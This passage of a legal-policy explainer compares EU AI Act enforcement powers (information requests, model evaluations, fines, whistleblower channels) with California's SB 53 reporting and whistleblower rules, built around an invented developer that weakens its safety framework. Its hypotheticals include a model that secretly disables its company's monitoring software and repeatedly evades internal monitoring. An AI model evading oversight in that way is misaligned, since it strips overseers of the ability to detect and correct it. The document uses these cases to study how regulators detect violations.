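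The wording of Article 91 may have added to the confusion. It requires each request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not the fine for giving no answer. A company that gave no answer would have a weak defence in saying that nobody warned it, because Article 91 makes the answer compulsory and Article 101 expressly allows a fine for not complying.

For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover.

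| Type of request | Must the company answer? | Maximum fine for silence | Maximum fine for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a model, under Article 91 | Yes | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| About an AI system, by simple request | No | None | 1% or €7.5 million |
| About an AI system, by decision | Yes | 3% or €15 million, plus possible daily penalties | 1% or €7.5 million |

When the AI Office issues a decision demanding information about an AI system, it can charge the company up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it doesn't comply. For model providers, Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only a power to fine. A model provider that has already decided to accept a fine may therefore have less reason to comply quickly than the provider of a chatbot.

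The maximum fine is the same for silence and for a false answer, but the Commission has to prove different things. Silence is simple to prove because the Commission needs only the request, the deadline and the absence of a reply. To show that an answer was false, it needs evidence of the truth, which may exist only inside the company. An incomplete answer falls between the two. If the company in the example sends its new framework but leaves out staff objections, the Commission has to learn that the objections exist before it can call the answer incomplete.

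In either case, a fine requires that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an error that a careful company could not have avoided would not justify one. But a company that approves an answer without checking it may well be negligent, even if it believed the answer was true.

### Testing the model

The AI Office may need more than documents, particularly if it doubts the company's own test results. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient. It may also evaluate the model to investigate EU-level systemic risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, even if it has not requested information first.

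The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must first adopt a decision that specifies the type of access, the conditions and the deadline. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can be very extensive:

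- an API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model and receives its answers
- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure on which the company hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees.

The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so the provider can't offer a connection too slow for thousands of tests. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train the model to pass them.

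In the example, the AI Office might rerun the weapons-related test through an API. If the model scored 45 percent instead of the 30 percent the company reported, it would exceed even the new threshold, and the company would have to explain the difference. The company might have tested the model badly or tested an earlier version. With access to the weights, the evaluators could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous questions and then measure how well it answers them.

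A test of the model can't show how the company made its decisions, such as whether a safety committee approved the release or who proposed the new threshold. The AI Office has to get that information from documents or people. For AI systems, Article 75a lets its officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models. If the company also offers a chatbot, an inspection of the chatbot business might turn up relevant documents, which the Act lets the AI Office use for purposes of the Act. But the company could object if the AI Office inspected the chatbot business only to build a case about the model.

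### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel.

When the Commission assesses experts' independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an expert's appointment if it has serious doubts about their independence.

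The independence test may be hard to apply strictly. Much of the relevant experience comes from testing models for the companies that make them, and Christoph says there are few qualified independent evaluators. Under its own regulation, the European Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so a recent one does not automatically disqualify an expert. An evaluator who worked last year for a rival of the company in the example could still be appointed, though the company would probably object.

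### Corrective measures and market restrictions

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

The Commission can request that a company take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has led to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It can request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

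The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, on which the framework commitments depend. On a literal reading, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before it could tell a company to bring its risk assessment into line with Article 55. The text requires no such evaluation before the Commission restricts the model, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore find it easier to justify taking a dangerous model off the market than ordering the company to fix a bad framework.

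This may be a drafting oversight, and the Commission has ways around it. It could rely on the duty to cooperate in Article 53(3), which does fall under the first kind of measure. The company would have a decent argument against that, because using a general duty to cooperate for this purpose would make the choice of articles in Article 93 pointless. The Commission could also fine the company for breaching Article 55 and expect it to repair the framework to avoid a second fine.

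Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. The company in the example might offer to restore the stronger safeguards within two weeks and have an outside evaluator check them. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

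A settlement of this kind can produce safeguards sooner than a long dispute over a fine. But the Commission has to be able to tell whether the company has kept its commitment, and it can reopen the proceedings if the company hasn't. The rules for AI systems expressly allow a fine for breaking a binding commitment, while Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93. A company could argue that Article 101 doesn't cover a commitment it offered without being asked. The Commission could avoid that argument by fining the company for the original breach.

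### Interim measures

An evaluation can take months, and a dangerous model could cause harm in the meantime. The European Commission's implementing regulation therefore allows it to order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, which can include keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

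In the example, a late document would not justify such an order, but the missing safeguards might if there were also credible evidence that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon.

A company could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention them. The Commission introduced them in a regulation meant to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and a company could argue that keeping a product off the market is too large a step to count as a procedural detail. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an interim order only lets it do so earlier. Both arguments are plausible, and a court would probably hear them the first time the Commission blocks a major release.

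### How a broken Code commitment becomes a breach of the Act

The company in the example has broken a commitment in the Code, but the Commission can't fine it for that alone. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and the Code is not part of the Act. The July amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The Commission must therefore identify a duty in the Act that the company also breached. For a safety framework, that will usually be the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

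How hard this is depends on the failure:

- **The company sends its framework a week late.** The Commission would struggle to show that the delay alone made the risk assessment or the safeguards inadequate. Article 55 contains no five-day deadline.
- **The company has no framework.** This is a much stronger case. A company could in theory assess its risks carefully without writing down its method, but it would find that difficult to prove.
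- **The company skips a test that its framework requires.** The Commission could use the framework as evidence that the company itself considered the test necessary. The company would have to show that it assessed the risk in some other adequate way.
- **The company raises a threshold and releases a model without safeguards.** The Commission could argue that the company failed to mitigate a known risk, which is a breach of Article 55 whatever the framework says.

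In the last case, the old framework would help the Commission, because in it the company had written that such a model needed stronger safeguards. The company would reply that newer research had shown the old threshold to be too cautious, for example because models could score 30 percent by repeating textbook facts. This explanation would be far more believable if the company had written the changelog before it had the model's test results than if it had written it a week after.

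Under this argument, unlike under SB 53, a company could disclose the new threshold honestly and on time and still be in breach because its safeguards were too weak.

If a framework is late or missing, the Commission's easier option is to request it under Article 91 and set its own deadline. A company that misses that deadline can be fined for failing to comply with the request, without any argument about what Article 55 requires. This works only if the document exists, because a company with no framework could truthfully answer that it has none. That answer would, however, be strong evidence in a case under Article 55.

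The Commission might also rely on the Act's procedural duties. The Future of Life Institute argues that "relevant provisions" probably include the duty to cooperate in Article 53(3) and the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. If so, a company that withheld its framework for months despite repeated informal requests could be in breach before it received a formal one. The Commission would still have reason to send a formal request, because it would make the case much simpler.

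### What changes when a company signs the Code

According to Commission guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and signatories benefit from "increased trust". Companies that have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail, according to Christoph.

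A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it complies with Article 55 by explaining, for each measure in the Code's safety chapter, whether it follows the measure, does something equivalent or has a reason to do neither. It could also submit the framework it publishes under SB 53, but that would leave gaps because the EU defines systemic risk more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk.

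If the company in the example had not signed, the five-day deadline would not have applied to it, but its decision to release the model without the stronger safeguards would be just as open to challenge under Article 55.

Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in a code of practice into account, but does not specify whether they should lower the fine or raise it. Companies will expect a reduction, and a signatory that made one mistake while following the rest of the Code has a good claim to it. The claim is weaker if the company signed and then ignored its commitments. Its signature could then help the Commission prove negligence, because the company can hardly say it didn't know what the AI Office expected.

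### Models from before August 2025

The Commission also has to check whether the duties apply yet, since models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models qualify for this later deadline and to document their reasoning.

The rule could decide whether the company in the example can be fined, because it released its model in March 2027. Suppose the company built that model on the same large pre-training run as a model it had sold in the EU since June 2025. The two may then count as one model, which would give the company a strong defence against a fine for the March release. The defence would fail if the March release came from a new pre-training run.

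The Commission could use an Article 91 request to establish whether the model is old, since the company has the training records. The company might object that it owes no answers about an old model before August 2027. The Commission would reply that it can't assess compliance without knowing whether the model is old.

### Formal proceedings and preliminary findings

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings, so a request doesn't mean that a company is already facing a fine. It opens proceedings when it wants to consider a fine. If it finds no grounds for one, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. It can reopen them, for example if the company gave it misleading information or the risks from the model change significantly.

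Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The draft of the implementing regulation set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission may set a longer period or extend it on a reasoned request, and it doesn't have to consider late submissions.

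The response must be in writing and may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence in the annexes. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is a short time to respond if the findings rest on a technical evaluation that took months, because the company may want to repeat the tests first. A company that expects adverse findings would be wise to begin testing when it receives the request for access.

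### Access to the Commission's file

The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted.

The unredacted file normally goes only to a limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company under investigation. They may not share the documents with anyone who hasn't signed the same terms, including their client. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, both that person and the company must tell the Commission.

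These restrictions matter because the file may contain other companies' secrets. To show that the safeguards in the example were inadequate, the Commission might compare them with those of two rivals. The company has a right to test that comparison, but the rivals don't want its engineers to read their security plans. The arrangement lets an outside expert check the comparison, but she can't discuss the details with the engineers who know the model best.

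In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh its value to the defence. The Commission also doesn't disclose its own internal documents or those of the AI Board and the scientific panel. The company may use the documents it obtains only in proceedings under the AI Act, so it couldn't use a rival's documents to defend itself against the California Attorney General.

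### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the company continues or repeats the conduct, the five years begin on the day it stops.

Any step the Commission takes for its investigation restarts the period. The Commission's regulation gives four examples: a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. Technical compliance dialogues are not listed. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that they also count, but a short formal request would be safer.

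If the company in the example hands over its framework on 1 June 2027 and the AI Office takes no further step, the Commission could fine it for the delay until about 1 June 2032. If the AI Office instead sends a formal request on 1 June 2030, the five-year period starts again and ends in June 2035. Further steps could restart it again, but only up to twice the original period, which here would end in June 2037. Time during which a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice doesn't count.

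The time limit is therefore unlikely to protect a company from a fine if the AI Office is paying attention. It matters more for violations that nobody notices for years, such as a skipped test that a former employee reveals in 2033.

### The size of the fine

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million.

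| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

The rule can be harsh on small companies. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined three-quarters of it. The Act caps smaller companies' fines concerning AI systems at the *lower* of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such exception. The Commission would have to rely on proportionality to avoid an absurd result.

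For the largest developers, the EU's maximum fine is far higher than California's. On the broad reading of SB 53, and if violations are not counted by the day, the invented company's conduct could cost it at most $4 million. If its turnover were €30 billion, the EU maximum would be €900 million.

Article 101 does not specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the violation or the one before the fine. The choice can matter a great deal in a fast-growing industry. If turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the maximum fine triples from €300 million to €900 million. EU competition cases normally use the year before the decision, and the Commission would probably do the same here. The article also doesn't specify whether a subsidiary's fine depends on the turnover of its whole corporate group. Christoph assumes that it does and puts the maximum for Google's parent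 company, Alphabet, above €9 billion.

It is also unclear whether each violation has its own maximum fine. A company that weakens its safeguards and then lies about them in reply to a request gives the Commission two grounds for a fine. This uncertainty matters less than it does under SB 53, because a single maximum is large enough for the Commission to punish both violations.

To set the actual amount, the Commission must consider:

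- the nature of the infringement
- its gravity
- its duration
- whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate
- any binding commitments the company made under Article 93, and its commitments under a code of practice.

The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Act gives no starting amount and no scale, so nobody can calculate a likely fine in advance. The Commission would find a fine near the maximum very hard to defend if a framework arrived two weeks late and contained nothing alarming. It could justify a much larger fine than in that case if a company knew that its model was dangerous, released it without safeguards and concealed the test results for a year.

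The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money. That period restarts when the Commission, or a member state acting for it, takes steps to enforce payment.

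## What regulators learn from company filings and from employees

Before a regulator can penalize a company for breaking its safety framework, it must learn of the violation, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The regulator gets some of that evidence from documents the law requires companies to submit, and some from employees who choose to disclose it.

### Incident reports in California

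Developers report critical safety incidents to OES through an online portal that also accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OES still had no official reporting system in early 2026, when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* referred company lawyers to the contact details on the agency's website.

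Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as critical, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to include the date the company discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date, and SB 53 doesn't define discovery.

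Suppose an engineer notices on 1 June that a model has secretly disabled the company's monitoring software, and a manager concludes on 20 June that this was a critical safety incident. The company reports it on 1 July and gives 20 June as the date of discovery, which would make the report timely. OES can't tell from the report that the engineer noticed the problem on 1 June.

Developers can send the 24-hour warning about an imminent risk to life to the police or another authority instead of OES, so OES may learn about the most urgent cases after other authorities do.

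An incident doesn't in itself violate SB 53, but the incident report can help the Attorney General find a violation. In the example, he could check whether the company promised a second monitoring system in its framework, and whether it claimed to have one in its latest transparency report.

Regulators can't learn from the reports about anything the company decides not to report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says SB 53 sets a "high bar", and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act didn't cover the OpenAI hack of July 2026. The deadline also gives a company little reason to look hard for incidents, because the company has nothing to report until it discovers one. Failing to look hard would violate SB 53 only if the company's framework had promised closer monitoring.

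OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

OES also receives large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless a developer sets another "reasonable" schedule in writing.

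SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assessed nothing during a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. OES has no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

The summaries would be most useful for catching contradictions. If a company told OES that a model had repeatedly evaded its internal monitoring, then wrote in a blog post that it had never seen such behaviour, the post would probably be a false statement under SB 53. But few people can make this comparison, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and OES must restrict access to personnel with a "specific need to know".

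Even a missing summary can be hard to interpret, because SB 53 creates no register of the companies it covers. As of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If another company sends no summary, OES first has to find out whether the company was required to send one.

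### Whether OES tells the Attorney General

OES receives these documents, but only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, and the act doesn't require OES to tell him anything. OES "may" send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General's department. It must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

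Neither the act nor the portal page sets out a procedure for alerting the Attorney General when an incident report looks late or contradicts a company's framework. OES must review these reports, but as an emergency agency it could check them only for danger to the public, without comparing them with the framework.

Whether Bonta can see the internal-use summaries is even less clear, because the permission to share doesn't mention them. He could argue that his investigators have a specific need to know. He could also subpoena the company's own copies, but he would first need a reason to suspect that they contain something useful.

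The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the two agencies work closely together to identify possible violations and warns that both need specialized expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at OES.

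Nobody outside the government can yet judge how well this works. The portal page doesn't give the number of reports received, and OES doesn't have to produce its first yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incident information until January 2027. A low number will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong, that the definition excluded most of what went wrong, or that companies didn't report it.

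### What redactions can hide

SB 53 allows developers to redact documents they publish. The redaction rule doesn't mention documents they send to OES, so a company can't use it to black out parts of an internal-use summary. However, the company can leave that information out when it writes the summary.

Redactions matter most in the framework itself, because SB 53 doesn't require the company to give anyone the full text. For example, a framework might say, "We will not release a model that scores above [redacted] on our biological-weapons test," and the company might later raise the hidden figure from 20 to 40 percent. It would have to publish and justify this change, but if it didn't, the public text would stay the same and readers couldn't tell that anything had changed.

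A reader would know from the company's description of the redaction that a number is missing and perhaps that the company considers it a security risk. The Attorney General would need the unredacted versions to learn that the number changed.

### What the AI Office learns from filings

The AI Office would be much better placed to catch this, at least if the company has signed the Code of Practice. It receives the unredacted framework, so it can compare the old threshold with the new one and check both against the test results in the Model Report. It also enforces the rules itself, so it doesn't have to pass the evidence to another agency.

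A signatory that skipped a test also has to disclose this in the yearly assessment of its framework. If it doesn't, the AI Office may notice that the testing described in the Model Report differs from what the signatory promised in its framework.

The Office can't spot missing information if the company puts a false statement in its place. A Model Report might say a test had 500 questions when the company asked only 50, or it might omit an objection from the head of safety. The Office could demand the test records under Article 91, but it would have to guess which of hundreds of claims to check.

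The serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires can help the Office discover that a safeguard failed or that the company never installed it. As in California, the company decides first whether an event qualifies as a serious incident.

Companies that haven't signed the Code must report serious incidents too, but the AI Office gets their frameworks and test results only if it asks for them.

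### Whom California protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees" of frontier developers, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI, this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident, or only the few people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading applies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

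The definition doesn't cover contractors. This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so contractors are likely to notice when a company cuts a test short. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is an employee. The rules also don't protect firms that evaluate models for developers.

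The narrow definition matters less when a developer violates its framework. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects *any* employee who tells a government agency about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. Since SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, an accountant who learns of a breach is protected if she reports it to an agency.

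A smaller frontier developer has no legal duty to follow a framework, so breaking the same promise might not violate any law. The accountant would need to point to some other violation, such as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

### What a covered employee can report, and to whom

A covered employee can also report a "specific and substantial" danger that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Suppose a company lawfully weakens its framework, publishes an honest justification and releases a model that a safety engineer thinks could help somebody build a biological weapon. The engineer can report this if she is a covered employee. An accountant who isn't one can't count on protection for the same report, because the company has complied with the law.

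The engineer needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, which is a fairly generous standard, but the requirement of catastrophic risk is much harder to meet. An engineer who expects 40 deaths doesn't meet the threshold of more than 50, and few people can estimate the harm from a new model that precisely. The Institute for Law & AI fears that this requirement will discourage reports. It also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law.

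Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate the problem. This list does not include OES, but any employee can report a legal violation to OES under the Labor Code. SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who go to the press.

A developer may not use a contract or company policy to stop covered employees from making these reports. It must also tell them about their rights, for example through a workplace notice. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes such notices.

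California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline for employees. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has gone further and publicly invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. New York's own law on AI safety disclosures does not take effect until January 2027.

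From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. The yearly report doesn't have to include reports from other employees, such as accountants, or state how many reports led to an investigation.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

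None of this goes to the state, but it creates records that the Attorney General can subpoena and that could be decisive in a case about a false statement. If the directors read in April that the company had skipped a promised test, and the company announced in May that it had followed its framework, it could hardly argue that the announcement was reasonable.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies several weaknesses in the channel:

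- The company's own lawyers could run it, although their duty is to the company rather than to the employee.
- SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company to look for the person behind an anonymous report. This is easier if only a small safety team can use the channel.
- An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. If she has an honest but poorly founded suspicion and the company identifies and dismisses her, she may have no claim under SB 53.

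Employees don't have to use the internal channel first. They can go straight to the Attorney General.

### Remedies for retaliation in California

If a company dismisses a covered employee after she makes a report, she can sue. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

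The court can grant a temporary injunction while the case continues. When deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the court can also make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

The state's penalty for retaliation is a much less serious threat to a company than the employee's own lawsuit. The Labor Code caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 53's $1 million maximum doesn't apply, because its penalty clause doesn't cover the whistleblower rules.

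SB 53 doesn't offer employees a reward for reporting. A well-paid engineer who reports has a lot to lose and no money to gain, even if the law gives her a strong case if she loses her job.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in late November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

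A whistleblower can write to the EU's AI Office in any official EU language and upload documents without giving her name. The Office can then ask her questions through a secure inbox while she remains anonymous. This makes vague reports much more useful, because the Office can follow up on "they skipped the safety tests" by asking which tests, for which model, and who has the records.

The Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It should report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

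Three staff members receive all the reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The group had some input into the channel's policies, so it isn't impartial, but it acknowledges that it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

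The Commission's page doesn't give the number of reports it has received. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes separate, non-anonymous channels for complaints by companies and the public.

### Who has legal protection in the EU

Anonymity protects a whistleblower only until her employer identifies her. After that, she has to rely on the EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, which has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported such a breach only if the breach also fell under another area it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

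The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. The Future of Life Institute lists contractors, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The employer has to prove that any harm to the whistleblower's position was unrelated to her report. If it can't, she can get her job back with full back pay.

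The directive can also protect a person who goes public, for instance if the authorities haven't responded properly within three months or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

But each member state has written its own law to implement the directive, and the Commission found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement. The Future of Life Institute therefore expects the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case to Brussels. A whistleblower may have to choose between legal certainty and the AI Office's expertise.

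To qualify for protection under the directive, an employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has breached the AI Act. An employee who reports only that her company sent its framework to the AI Office a week late may not qualify, because the Code, not the Act, sets that deadline. An employee who reports missing safeguards has a better claim under Article 55. The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model.

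The largest gap in protection is for staff outside the EU. The directive protects people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people elsewhere whose employment contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the AI Office's tool, but the directive won't protect her. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests that some US staff could get protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. They would have to follow a separate procedure, ideally with a lawyer.

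### One skipped safeguard, two regulators

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that any model above a certain threshold will have a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The company has also signed the Code of Practice. In March 2027, it releases a model above that threshold before the filter is ready. It states in both its California transparency report and its EU Model Report that all the required safeguards are in place. An engineer in San Francisco who worked on the filter knows that this is false.

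The filings alone would probably not expose the company. Nobody has been harmed, so there is no incident to report. The company's summaries to OES cover internal use, and its reports on the released model contain the false claim.

In California, the engineer can report the company to the Attorney General for two violations, breaking its framework and making a false statement about it. She doesn't have to show that the missing filter endangered anybody. Her work on the filter probably makes her a covered employee, and the Labor Code protects her even if it doesn't. If she tells the Attorney General that the launch checklist marks the filter as unfinished, he can subpoena that checklist instead of asking for every document about the release.

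She could send the same information to the AI Office, which already has the Model Report. The Office can compare the report's claim with her account and then demand the checklist under Article 91. If only five people had seen the checklist, a very specific request could reveal her identity. The Office could instead ask for the checklists of several releases, which would take longer to read but make it harder to guess who had talked.

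If the company identifies her, her legal protection depends on where she reported. The directive doesn't cover her Californian contract, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. She would be safer if she also reported to California's Attorney General, but she would still have to show that this report, and not only the one to Brussels, contributed to her dismissal.

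California's Attorney General might not be able to forward a covered employee's report to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 allows him to send such reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention the AI Office.

Other people who noticed the missing filter would be in a different position:

| Who reports the missing filter | Protected for telling California's Attorney General? | Protected by the EU directive for telling the AI Office? |
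|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer in San Francisco, Californian contract | Yes | No |
| Accountant in San Francisco, Californian contract | Yes, because the company broke the law | No |
| Contractor in San Francisco, Californian contract | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | No |
| Engineer in Dublin, Irish contract | Probably not | Yes |
| Contractor in Dublin, Irish contract | Probably not | Yes |

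The contractor in San Francisco has the least protection. She can contact either regulator, but if the company ends her contract, neither SB 53 nor the directive is likely to help her.

### Independent audits as a check on filings

An outside auditor could find the missing filter without an employee having to risk their job. The auditor could ask for the launch checklist, compare it with the framework, and test whether the model blocks questions about pathogens.

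California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 before it passed, but two laws from September 2026 prepare for outside checks. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess models for safety and risk, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

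The two laws seem to regulate who can carry out an audit more than they require developers to have one. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to require independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 already makes companies write. The recommendations he released on 18 November are not law, but they call for mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and for expanded incident reporting. He would probably not have needed to propose mandatory testing and verification if SB 813 already required them.

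Illinois has gone further and will require yearly audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that operates in several states might use the results of an Illinois audit elsewhere. An audit finding that the developer had skipped a test would also be useful evidence for California's Attorney General, if he could obtain it.

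An auditor who reads only the documents that the company selects has much the same problem as OES. To uncover more, she needs access to test records and staff, and the freedom to pick which releases to examine. If the company hires her and can replace her the next year, she also has a reason not to look too closely, which is why the independence standards in AB 1405 matter.

Vague promises are as hard for an auditor to check as for a court. If an auditor visits once a year, a model released just after her visit could be on the market for almost 12 months before she discovers that the filter is missing.

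## How outside groups find violations, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outside groups don't receive the confidential filings, and most have no source inside the company, so they work from what the company publishes. They save and compare every version of its framework, check the date and justification of each change, and compare the report on each new model with the company's promises in the framework.

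Several groups do part of this work:

- The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, rated how well sixteen companies had kept the promises they made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.
- SaferAI, another non-profit, scores frameworks against a long list of criteria and publishes its reasons for each score.
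- AI Lab Watch, a website, rates companies on a wider range of safety practices and has commented on new versions of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute does something similar in its AI Safety Index.
- METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the published frameworks with their publication and update dates in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Comparing versions of a framework

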